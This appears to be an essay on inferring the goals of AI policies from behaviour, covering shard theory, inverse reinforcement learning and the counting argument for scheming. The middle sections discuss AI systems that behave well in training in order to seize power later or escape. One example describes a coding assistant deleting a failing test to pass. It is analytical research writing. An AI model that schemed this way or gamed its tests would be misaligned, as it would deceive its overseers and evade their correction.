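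A similar table for the mouse would list the best move for every possible picture of a maze. The earlier tests for habit would not reveal that the mouse was using a table. The mouse would take detours, follow the cheese and ignore the corner, because someone had stored the right response to each change. A dispositional theorist can either accept that this mouse wants cheese or, like Block, add a condition about how the dispositions arise.

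The table divides neatly into responses, not into wants. An engineer could change the move for one picture without affecting any other, but would have to rewrite a vast number of entries to stop the mouse seeking cheese.

No trained network could be a complete table of this kind. A 10 by 10 maze has about 10⁵⁴ possible arrangements of walls, and with 100 positions for the mouse and 100 for the cheese, that makes about 10⁵⁸ pictures. A network with a billion weights is far too small to store a separate response to each. If it does well in mazes chosen at random, it must exploit some regularity among them, though it could still have memorised responses to the mazes it was trained on.

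Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the picture is blue enough. When it meets a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram and leaves the projector alone. If someone fitted a lens that swapped blue and yellow, it would fire at yellow objects. This behaviour does not fit a desire to rid the world of blue, which someone who watched the robot destroy blue objects all day might attribute to it.

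On Smith's formula, the robot does not want less blue, because it is not inclined to do whatever it believes would reduce the amount of blue. It responds to blue in the picture in only one way. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that on Stalnaker's more generous theory, a basic reinforcement learner could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. The robot hardly does even this, and we can predict its behaviour better by describing it as firing at blue patches than by attributing any want to it.

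### Wants that depend on the situation

A system may be guided only some of the time by something more flexible than a fixed response. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory is mainly a theory of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, explains that they treat values as shards, which are influences on decisions that form through learning from reward and become active in particular contexts. For example, if a friend's smile triggers your brain's reward system, learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this creates a shard that steers you towards friendship in similar situations.

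David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes a simpler case, in which a child sees a bright red disk, reaches for it and tastes a lollipop. Learning then strengthens the link between seeing red disks and reaching. If crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to grab, learning strengthens the crying too, and the two responses join into a longer chain. The introduction to an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) raises the question of whether advanced AI will ruthlessly maximise a single utility function or have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

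In Turner and Pope's account, shards compete by bidding for plans. Suppose the mouse has a cheese shard that bids 10 divided by the number of steps to the cheese, and a corner shard that always bids 2. When the cheese is eight steps away, the cheese shard bids 1.25 and the mouse heads for the corner. If the route brings the mouse within four steps of the cheese, the bid rises to 2.5 and the mouse turns towards the cheese.

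Such a mouse may still have separable wants. If each shard is an identifiable circuit, an engineer could remove the cheese shard and leave the corner shard in place. But the wants have no fixed order of strength, since the mouse chooses the cheese over the corner when the cheese is four steps away and the corner over the cheese when it is eight steps away. An interpreter could restore the order by treating near cheese and distant cheese as different outcomes. But the more finely we divide the outcomes, the closer the attributed wants come to a list of what the mouse does in each position.

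Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, offers another way to describe mixed cases. On his view, to have a belief is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go there for a beer, and feel surprised if there is none. A person doesn't need every disposition in the cluster, but the more of the central ones they have, the more apt it is to attribute the belief to them. In some intermediate cases, neither yes nor no is the right answer to whether they have it.

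One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who learned Spanish at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. In some situations she is quite sure of the rule, and in others she acts as though it were false, so Schwitzgebel denies that she is, say, 60 per cent confident of it. He thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

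Schwitzgebel briefly extends the idea to desires, with the example of someone who greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others for no clear reason. The mouse with two shards is similar. It pursues cheese single-mindedly at close range, so its want is not half-hearted. A blocked passage would excuse its failure to reach distant cheese, in Schwitzgebel's sense, but nothing excuses it for ignoring distant cheese that it could easily reach. Describing the mouse as wanting cheese helps predict what it will do when cheese is beside it, but would mislead someone designing a large maze.

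Many context-dependent wants are not in between in this way. Someone who wants water only when thirsty, for example, has an ordinary desire. The in-between verdict suits cases where the stereotype breaks down without any condition that we recognise as an excuse, so a shard with a clear trigger might count as a definite want with a limited range.

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so, as *AI Wellbeing* points out, an AI system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer, even if it behaved consistently. Theorists who want to use his approach only for prediction can leave those dispositions out. A difficulty for shard theory is that it has no exact rule for counting the shards in a network.

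### Compassion and cage handling

In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing every task on a factory farm as efficiently as possible. They are equally intelligent and fit. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and disgust will distract Bob, and he will handle the animals more gently when pushing them into cages.

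Bob's compassion affects what he notices, how he moves and what he aims at, so nobody could remove it without changing his other abilities. Yet he plainly wants animals not to suffer, and this want explains both his donations and his clumsiness. If human wants can be this hard to separate, it would be unreasonable to require that a network's wants be strictly separable before attributing wants to it.

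The mouse's want for cheese might likewise depend on weights it also uses to see walls. If an engineer set those weights to zero, the mouse would stop seeking cheese and also bump into things. A dispositional theorist should say that the original mouse wanted cheese, provided it pursued cheese flexibly across many mazes. As Dennett would say, the pattern is real whether or not some part of the network corresponds to it. The engineer's failure to remove the want alone would not prove that it was inseparable from the mouse's ability to see walls, because a more careful change to the same weights might remove only the cheese-seeking.

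Carlsmith doesn't think that values and abilities always mix so thoroughly. Spies work effectively for governments they despise, and many people do good work just for the money.

### A learned value of 5

Suppose Q-learning has given the mouse a value of 5, its estimate of future reward, for turning right at a certain fork. The turn may have led to something worth 10 half the time (0.5 × 10 = 5), or to something worth 6.25 eight times in ten (0.8 × 6.25 = 5). If the mouse has kept only the 5, nothing in it distinguishes the two histories.

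This resembles the case in which the mouse turned right while the cheese was hidden and three explanations fitted, except that the mouse in that case might have had a definite belief and a definite want that an observer could not identify. Here, the mouse may have only the product of belief and want. If so, no present fact about it makes the chance 0.5 rather than 0.8, and the split between belief and want is indeterminate.

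If a mouse stored the two numbers separately and learned that the right turn now always led to the reward, it would raise the turn's value to 10 in the first case and 6.25 in the second. If turning left had a value of 8, the mouse would switch to the right only in the first case. A mouse that stored only the 5 couldn't use this information. It would have to try the turn repeatedly while its estimate gradually rose, and it couldn't learn even this way once its weights were fixed. Dickinson used a lever test to look for a similar insensitivity in rats.

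Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Under this definition, the 5 itself would presumably encode something the mouse values. But the 5 would have been lower if the same prize had been rarer in training, and people don't ordinarily value a prize less because it is harder to win.

Fusion in one number need not mean fusion throughout the policy. Suppose that a coloured light at the fork indicates how likely the prize is, and a picture shows whether the prize is cheese or a nut. After training, the mouse has these values for turning right:

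| Prize | Red light | Amber light | Green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Nut | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Cheese has twice the value of a nut under every light, so we can describe the mouse as preferring cheese to nuts and as expecting a prize most under the green light, even if it stores six separate numbers. The table does not determine the exact chances or prize values. Chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 fit it if cheese is worth 10 and a nut 5, and chances of 0.16, 0.4 and 0.64 fit it if cheese is worth 12.5 and a nut 6.25.

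A dispositional theorist could reasonably say that this mouse wants cheese more than nuts, since it shows the same preference in all its choices. With a single value of 5 there is no such pattern, so the theorist should attribute only a tendency to turn right.

### Goals written in a file

The design of some AI agents avoids most of these difficulties. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a language model and a memory stream, which is a file where a program records observations, plans and goals as English sentences. The program passes the most relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen.

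One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the town's residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans. *AI Wellbeing* proposes that a sentence in the agent's file of the form "You desire that P" is the best candidate for the agent's desire that P. Such a sentence has a meaning, helps to cause what the agent does, and behaves much as common sense expects of a desire. These are the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for a theory to posit beliefs and desires.

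A want written as a sentence in a file is about as separable as a want could be, because someone can delete that sentence and leave the rest of the file alone. But deleting it might not remove the want. If the file still recorded the party invitations, the model might infer from them that there was a party to plan, and keep planning it.

The sentence also affects behaviour only because the model's weights dispose it to act on such sentences. A model that had learned to refuse certain requests might ignore some of the goals in its file, and a different model could behave differently with the same file. The weights may therefore add wants that nobody wrote down, and the earlier questions still apply to those.

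Another example in *AI Wellbeing* is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its instructions give it the goal of discovering and accomplishing as much as possible. Whenever it makes a new item, it saves the method in a library of skills for later use. An engineer could change the goal and keep the library. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains.

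### Counting the possible goals

Whether trained networks have anything like a goal slot affects an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to the argument, which Carlsmith's report discusses at length, a system that behaves well because it has the intended goal must have one of a fairly narrow set of goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve all of them. Because there are more ways to be a schemer, we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

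Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and in one experiment researchers trained a network to add using only 992 of them. Each of the other 99,999,008 problems has 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get most of the remaining sums wrong, so a counting argument implies that the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else, but it learned to add.

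They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We could make any event 50 per cent likely by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

One way to rescue the counting argument is to apply the principle of indifference only to the most basic facts, which explain the rest. If training first settled a goal and the behaviour followed from it, we could count goals without counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", on which a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. Belrose later explained that the case for reductionism was a fallback, because the counting argument already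 fails for anyone who rejects indifference.

In their view, even an explicit inner objective may not be a system's goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the scorer's weaknesses, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than cunning ways to prevent lawsuits. What the system does depends on the scorer and the language model together.

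This example shows that a component labelled "objective" can be a bad guide to behaviour. It is a weaker objection to a functional account, which does not identify wants by their labels. Someone can also accept that goals depend on dispositions, as Smith and Stalnaker do, without thinking that it is up to observers whether a system has goals. If a policy would pursue the same outcome by new means in a wide range of new situations, it has a goal in the sense that matters for predicting scheming, even if it has no separate component for goals.

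In the comments below the essay, defenders of counting reply that we should count weight settings, not functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this way of counting predicts that networks will learn to add. One commenter argues that it still favours unintended goals, because a program that sets its goal to whatever happens to be in memory at the start is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. A sceptic answers that once we weight goals by simplicity, the number of possible goals contributes little to the conclusion. For example, after 600 heads in 1,000 coin tosses, almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

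The version of the counting argument with a gap after "the goal is" depends on the policy having a literal goal slot. Voyager has one, but people fill it. For a mouse with stored turns, there is no list of goals to count, and for one with competing shards, we would have to count combinations of shards and their triggers. The counting argument applies best when training both builds a slot and fills it. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, partly because networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than ones assembled from reusable modules. They also quote Beren Millidge's argument that full flexibility is inefficient, since a system must keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needs it.

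They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That figure is hard to justify from these objections alone, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but does not show that it is so improbable. They also give some other reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to react sharply to subtle signs that it could escape.

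### Clean and messy

Carlsmith does not assume that trained systems will have a goal slot. He calls a system's goal-directedness clean if its cognition divides into a goal and an engine for pursuing goals. He calls it messy if the pursuit of the goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, which makes it hard to distinguish final goals from means, or either from beliefs and abilities. He treats this as a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also grab a cookie when passing the jar without having decided to.

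Training could redirect everything a clean system can do by changing the contents of its goal slot, but turning a messy, helpful system into a schemer might mean altering its tastes, habits and patterns of attention throughout. The change might also make it worse at its work, as Bob was. A schemer also has to calculate whether behaving well serves its goals, so that it can stop when it no longer does. Heuristics that simply make a system helpful do not need this extra control.

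AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably lead to winning, but is brittle in other respects. Carlsmith argues that it would need to be much more goal-directed before it would play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power. He adds that the same might hold for more capable systems, if their work demands less goal-directedness than such scheming does.

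He also says that messy motivation does not guarantee safety. Human motivation is messy, and people still seek power and deceive one another. Messiness mainly limits what we can infer. If a policy's wants depend on context and are hard to separate from its abilities, what it pursues in familiar situations is a weaker guide to what it will pursue in unfamiliar ones.

### Long tasks

Policies may become cleaner partly because people want AI systems to handle varied tasks and to cope when something goes wrong. Carlsmith thinks explicit reasoning about means and ends suits such work much better than brittle local rules. As described earlier, Soares argues that only a system that keeps correcting its course will finish a long project.

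A policy that corrects its errors is much more likely to complete a long project. Suppose that a project has 200 steps, that each step has a 2 per cent chance of an error, and that one uncorrected error ruins the project. A policy that never corrects errors succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If a policy repairs 95 per cent of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.1 per cent per step, and it succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Training that rewards finished projects would strongly favour the second policy.

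Training may also favour local rules, even in very capable systems, where speed matters and situations repeat. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader who relies on well-trained instincts often beats one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts would work badly for cryptocurrencies. A policy could also repair most of its errors with many separate fixes, such as one for a failed test and another for a missing file.

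Even where long tasks favour a single target, the target only needs to last as long as the task. A language agent can store the target in a file, check its progress against it, and start something unrelated the next day. Coherence within a project is therefore weak evidence of a want that persists across projects. A tester could look for such a want by rewriting the file halfway through the task. An agent whose coherence came from the file would switch to the new target, while one with a lasting aim of its own might keep drifting back towards the same outcome regardless of the file.

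## What can be proved about recovering goals from behaviour

When an agent keeps returning to one outcome, most people would infer that it wants that outcome. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how far such inferences can go when observers can see as much behaviour as they like. They represent a goal as a utility function or a reward function, which behaviour determines only in combination with assumptions about what the agent believes, how well it plans and what its goal can be about.

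### Every policy maximises something

Coherence arguments are meant to show that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that does anything else follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people took these arguments to imply that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) replies that every policy maximises some utility function, including policies nobody would call goal-directed.

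For any policy, we can define a utility function that it maximises. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function that gives it 1 for each twitch. If a policy acts at random, we can give 1 to every action it sometimes takes, and it will again get the highest possible score.

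This function only restates the policy. To write it down, we must already know what the policy does after every history, so it can't help us predict anything.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows such functions. As Levine presents it, an agent ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function if it can compare any two lotteries, has no preference cycles, does not abruptly reverse its preferences when chances change slightly, and does not change its ranking of two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one. These conditions do not restrict what can count as an outcome, so the twitching robot satisfies all of them if an outcome can be a whole history.

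Suppose instead that utility can depend only on where an agent ends up. The mouse with two shards chose the cheese over the corner only when the cheese was close. If either had higher utility, the mouse would choose it at any distance, so its choices fit only if the two have equal utility. If the mouse also gave up something it valued each time to get what it chose, even equal utilities would not fit. The claim that an agent maximises a utility function over final outcomes can therefore be false, which makes it worth testing. But behaviour alone can't show that utility ought to be restricted in this way, since a utility function over whole histories always fits too.

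Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates Shah's construction but argues against his conclusion. Levine gives one reason to expect a force towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, but poorer, so competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something. Training can have a similar effect, because a scoring rule that counts only cheese reached will weaken any habit of walking in circles. This is a good reason to expect many trained policies to care about outcomes, but it rests on facts about training and competition rather than on the theorem, which would hold even if every agent twitched.

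Most work on recovering goals makes the narrower assumption that a goal is a reward attached to single steps and that the agent maximises the sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows what this requires. If preferences meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, each step can be given a reward equal to the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to depend on the latest step alone, preferences must also meet a fifth condition, that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 and so never reverses it.

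A mouse that wants to eat exactly one piece of cheese violates this condition. It prefers a history with one meal to a history with none. If an extra meal is added to the start of both, its preference reverses, because the first history now contains two meals and the second contains one. No reward for single steps can express this preference unless the mouse's observations show whether it has already eaten.

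### Five cells and an agent that goes right

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and following its policy π from then on. A reward makes π optimal if and only if

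Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a. R lists the rewards, γ is the discount, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the alternative action. These inequalities are linear in R, so if two rewards satisfy them, any mixture of the two does as well.

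An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it presses "left" or "right", and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. The run never ends, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always presses right. Four very different reward functions make this behaviour optimal, as the values for cell 3 illustrate.

| Reward | Q for right in cell 3 | Q for left in cell 3 |
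|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step that finishes in cell 5 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 1 for each press of "right" | 10 | 9 |
| −1 for each step that finishes anywhere but cell 5 | −1 | −2.71 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 |

Right is at least as good as left in the other cells too. The condition does exclude some rewards. If the agent earned 1 only when it actually moved right, it would do better to keep stepping back from the end wall and forward again, so always pressing right would not be optimal.

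The zero reward fits because it makes every policy optimal. Martin points out in lecture slides that the same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. We can exclude such rewards by requiring the agent's choice to be strictly better than the alternatives, but infinitely many others remain. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell use a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. In the corridor this would favour a reward for cell 5 alone, but the agent's behaviour does not support this preference for simple rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* describes a more cautious approach, which Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2021. It computes the whole set of compatible rewards and leaves the choice among them until later.

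An experimenter can distinguish wanting to be in cell 5 from wanting to press right by adding four cells to the right end of the corridor. An agent rewarded for being in cell 5 will walk there and keep returning to it, while one rewarded for pressing right will continue to cell 9. But an agent that wants to be in whichever cell is last will also go to cell 9. To distinguish that agent from the one that wants to press right, the experimenter would have to bend the corridor so that its final stretch runs to the left.

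The penalty for being outside cell 5 is harder to tell from the reward for being inside it. The penalty is the same reward with 1 subtracted at every step, so both lead to the same behaviour as long as every run goes on forever. The behaviour differs if someone adds a door in cell 1 that ends the run. For an agent rewarded for being in cell 5, leaving is worth 0 and staying is worth 7.29, so it ignores the door. For an agent penalised for every step outside cell 5, staying is worth −2.71, so it leaves at once, even if going through the door carries a penalty of 1.

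### Differences that no choice reveals

Some changes to a reward make no difference in any corridor. According to the course notes *Inverse RL*, Ng, Harada and Russell studied one such family of changes in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next, after discounting. This leaves only the −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Every policy's total discounted reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This transformation is called potential-based shaping.

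Suppose Φ is 0 in cell 1, 1 in cell 2, and so on up to 4 in cell 5, and start with the zero reward. An agent walking right from cell 1 now gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for its four moves, then −0.4 for every step it spends at the far wall. The discounted total is exactly 0, as it is for every other path from cell 1. The agent therefore has no more reason to go right than one that wants nothing, although the first four rewards alone could suggest that it enjoys making progress.

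The cancellation doesn't depend on which moves are possible, so it holds for any layout as long as the discount stays the same. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible maze could not choose between R and R′. Since the difference never affects the agent's decisions, it seems better to treat R and R′ as two ways of writing down one goal than as a case of mild indeterminacy.

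Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify which transformations of a reward would leave each kind of evidence about it unchanged. They do the same for things people want to compute from a reward, such as the best policy. An ambiguity is harmless if the transformations that leave the evidence unchanged also leave the needed result unchanged. Whether the goal can be recovered therefore depends on what it is needed for. Evidence that can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping is good enough for training a new agent to do the same job, but not for saying which moments of the job the old agent valued.

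### The same choices from different odds

So far the observer has known how the corridor works and has assumed that the agent knows it too. Without that assumption, the observer can explain the same behaviour by different wants, if they are paired with different beliefs. For example, an agent might choose between acts A and B, whose results depend on whether it rains.

| | Chance of rain, dry | Value of A if rain, dry | Value of B if rain, dry | Expected value of A, B |
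|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 2 | 4, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Rain likely | 0.8, 0.2 | 6.25, 5 | 2.5, 15 | 6, 5 |

The agent chooses A on either account. Dividing each value by the factor by which its chance changed converts one account into the other. Rain became 1.6 times as likely, so its values of 10 and 4 become 6.25 and 2.5. Expected value depends only on the product of chance and value, so this rescaling works for any acts and any chances above 0. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed this ambiguity in a 1990 paper on utilities that vary with the state of the world.

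Watching the agent learn does not help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose it sees a barometer reading that is three times as likely in dry weather as in rain. On the even-odds account, A is now worth 4 and B 5.5. On the account where rain is likely, A is worth about 5.7 and B about 7.9. Both accounts predict that the agent switches to B. They will predict the same choice after any evidence, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is in each kind of weather.

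The usual remedy is to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains. We can then let the agent choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry, and infer from its choice which it thinks more probable. The assumption is reasonable if the prize is money, but false if it is an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain. For the mouse at the fork, the assumption would rule out the explanation that the mouse prefers its cheese on the right.

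A different experiment separates the accounts without this assumption. The agent gets a machine that it knows controls the weather. If the even-odds account is right, the agent will choose rain and then A, worth 10, over dry weather and then B, worth 6. If the other account is right, it will choose dry weather and then B, worth 15, over rain and then A, worth 6.25. Letting an agent change the state of the world reveals how much it values each state, which its bets do not reveal.

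### Perverse planners

An agent may also plan badly. People miss trains they want to catch, so an account of someone's wants has to allow for mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if we assume nothing about how rational an agent is. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

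Many absurd pairs pass this test. A perfectly rational planner fits if its reward is 1 for each action the policy takes, as in Shah's construction. A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, fits if its reward is −1 for each of those actions. A planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π fits with any reward. The agent in the corridor might love pressing right, hate it but be bad at avoiding it, or be indifferent to it.

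Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 50,000 bits. Any pair that yields the policy must contain nearly that much information, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. Each absurd pair needs the same 50,000 bits plus a few more lines, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does", so no other pair can be more than slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account is likely to be longer, because it specifies which of the agent's actions were mistakes and the policy does not.

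People can always find a silly explanation for behaviour, like a craving for a saucer of mud. The result shows further that a general preference for simple theories can't exclude such explanations, though some philosophers hoped it would. Excluding them requires a more specific assumption, for example that agents do not systematically choose what they think is worst. Few people would object to that assumption, but the same problem arises with much less extreme disagreements about what counts as a mistake. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test, its behaviour alone may not show whether it wanted a working program and blundered, or wanted only a passing score.

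The theorem assumes an observer who has only the policy. Someone who can look inside a trained network has evidence that the theorem leaves out.

### Choosing the environments

Behaviour can reveal a good deal about an agent's goals if the observer assumes that the agent plans well and knows its surroundings. *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can design environments, setting the consequences of actions freely, needs surprisingly few experiments to recover the reward as completely as is theoretically possible.

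A simplified version uses the gambles that decision theorists use to measure utility. The agent chooses between staying in cell 3 forever and a lottery that puts it forever in either its favourite or least favourite cell. Each choice lets the observer halve the possible range for cell 3's reward, so ten choices fix it to within about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can set up such a choice in every cell at once, so a longer corridor does not require many more experiments.

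*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gets a similar result without such complete control. It assumes an agent that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ measures how random its choices are. The agent then takes better actions more often, and how often it takes worse ones gives information about the differences in Q. If it presses right 90 per cent of the time in cell 4 and 70 per cent in cell 1, the difference in Q between right and left is 2.2λ in cell 4 and 0.85λ in cell 1, so the choice matters more to it in cell 4.

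Behaviour in one environment is still consistent with many rewards. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, by seeing the agent pursue it under two different discounts or in sufficiently different environments. Changing the discount works because the terms added by potential-based shaping no longer cancel. At a discount of 0.9, the rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for walking right balanced the later penalties of 0.4. At a discount of 0.5, the later penalties count for less, so an agent with these rewards would prefer to go right. Changing the environment works because the rewards in the theorem depend on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. If a button starts to lead somewhere new, shaping would have to change the reward for pressing it, but Cao and colleagues assume that the reward stays the same.

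All these results assume that the agent keeps the same reward in each new environment and acts well there. The mouse may meet neither condition. Its weights no longer change, nobody can explain a lottery to it, and it may act badly in an unfamiliar maze. A language agent that can read a description of the rules comes closer to meeting the conditions, though an observer would still have to check that it understood and believed what it read.

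### Recovering beliefs from known goals

Conversely, an observer who knows what an agent wants can try to infer what it believes from its behaviour. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores by curing the patient. Which treatment works depends on a hidden factor. The experimenter sets the chance α that the factor is present, tells the agent this value, and raises it until the agent changes its choice.

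Suppose the first treatment works only when the factor is present, the second works only when it is absent, and the agent switches between them at α = 0.4. At that point it must expect equal benefit from both, so 0.4 times the cure rate it expects from the first equals 0.6 times the rate it expects from the second. It therefore believes that the first treatment is 1.5 times as effective in patients with the factor as the second is in patients without it. Observing the agent under further interventions gives more equations of this kind.

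Richens and Everitt formalised this method in a theorem in 2024. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under every intervention in a large family, an observer can use its choices to work out an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's choices are perfect, the model is exact. The theorem covers only single decisions that don't alter the variables that determine utility, so it leaves out long chains of consequences. With Abel, they later proved a companion result for agents that pursue sequences of sub-goals. For sequences of n sub-goals, the error in each probability the observer extracts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so sequences a hundred times as long give errors a tenth of the size.

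Levine cautions that this model is the one implied by the agent's competent responses, and that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents it. Someone who accepts Stalnaker's account of belief as a disposition to act may not see this as a problem, because an agent with a known goal and enough competence has beliefs in roughly that sense. But we can't use the theorem to identify the agent's goal.

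### Predicting a new situation

Operators usually want to predict a system's behaviour more than to fully describe its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out in an environment where the observer has never seen the agent. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that the observer's data include the utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in its training environment.

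In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which also affects the disease, has two levels. The patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see.

| Type | Blood pressure level | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
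| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 are already at that level, so their results stay the same. The data don't show what would happen to types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60 per cent of patients. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that match the data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the second, the figures are 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice.

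Treatment 1 is sure to work for 40 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Each might also work for another 60 per cent. Their bound on the advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it, therefore runs from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range includes 0, so either choice is possible.

When the AI has no further information about the patient, their theorem lets the observer rule out a decision exactly when the share of all patients for whom some alternative is known to work is greater than the share for whom that decision is known to work plus the share the data do not cover. If 90 per cent of patients in training had been at level 1, and the treatments had worked at that level for 60 and 40 per cent of all patients, the observer could rule out the worse treatment, because 0.6 is more than 0.4 + 0.1. Data from several environments can narrow the range. But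 if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, he cannot rule out any decision.

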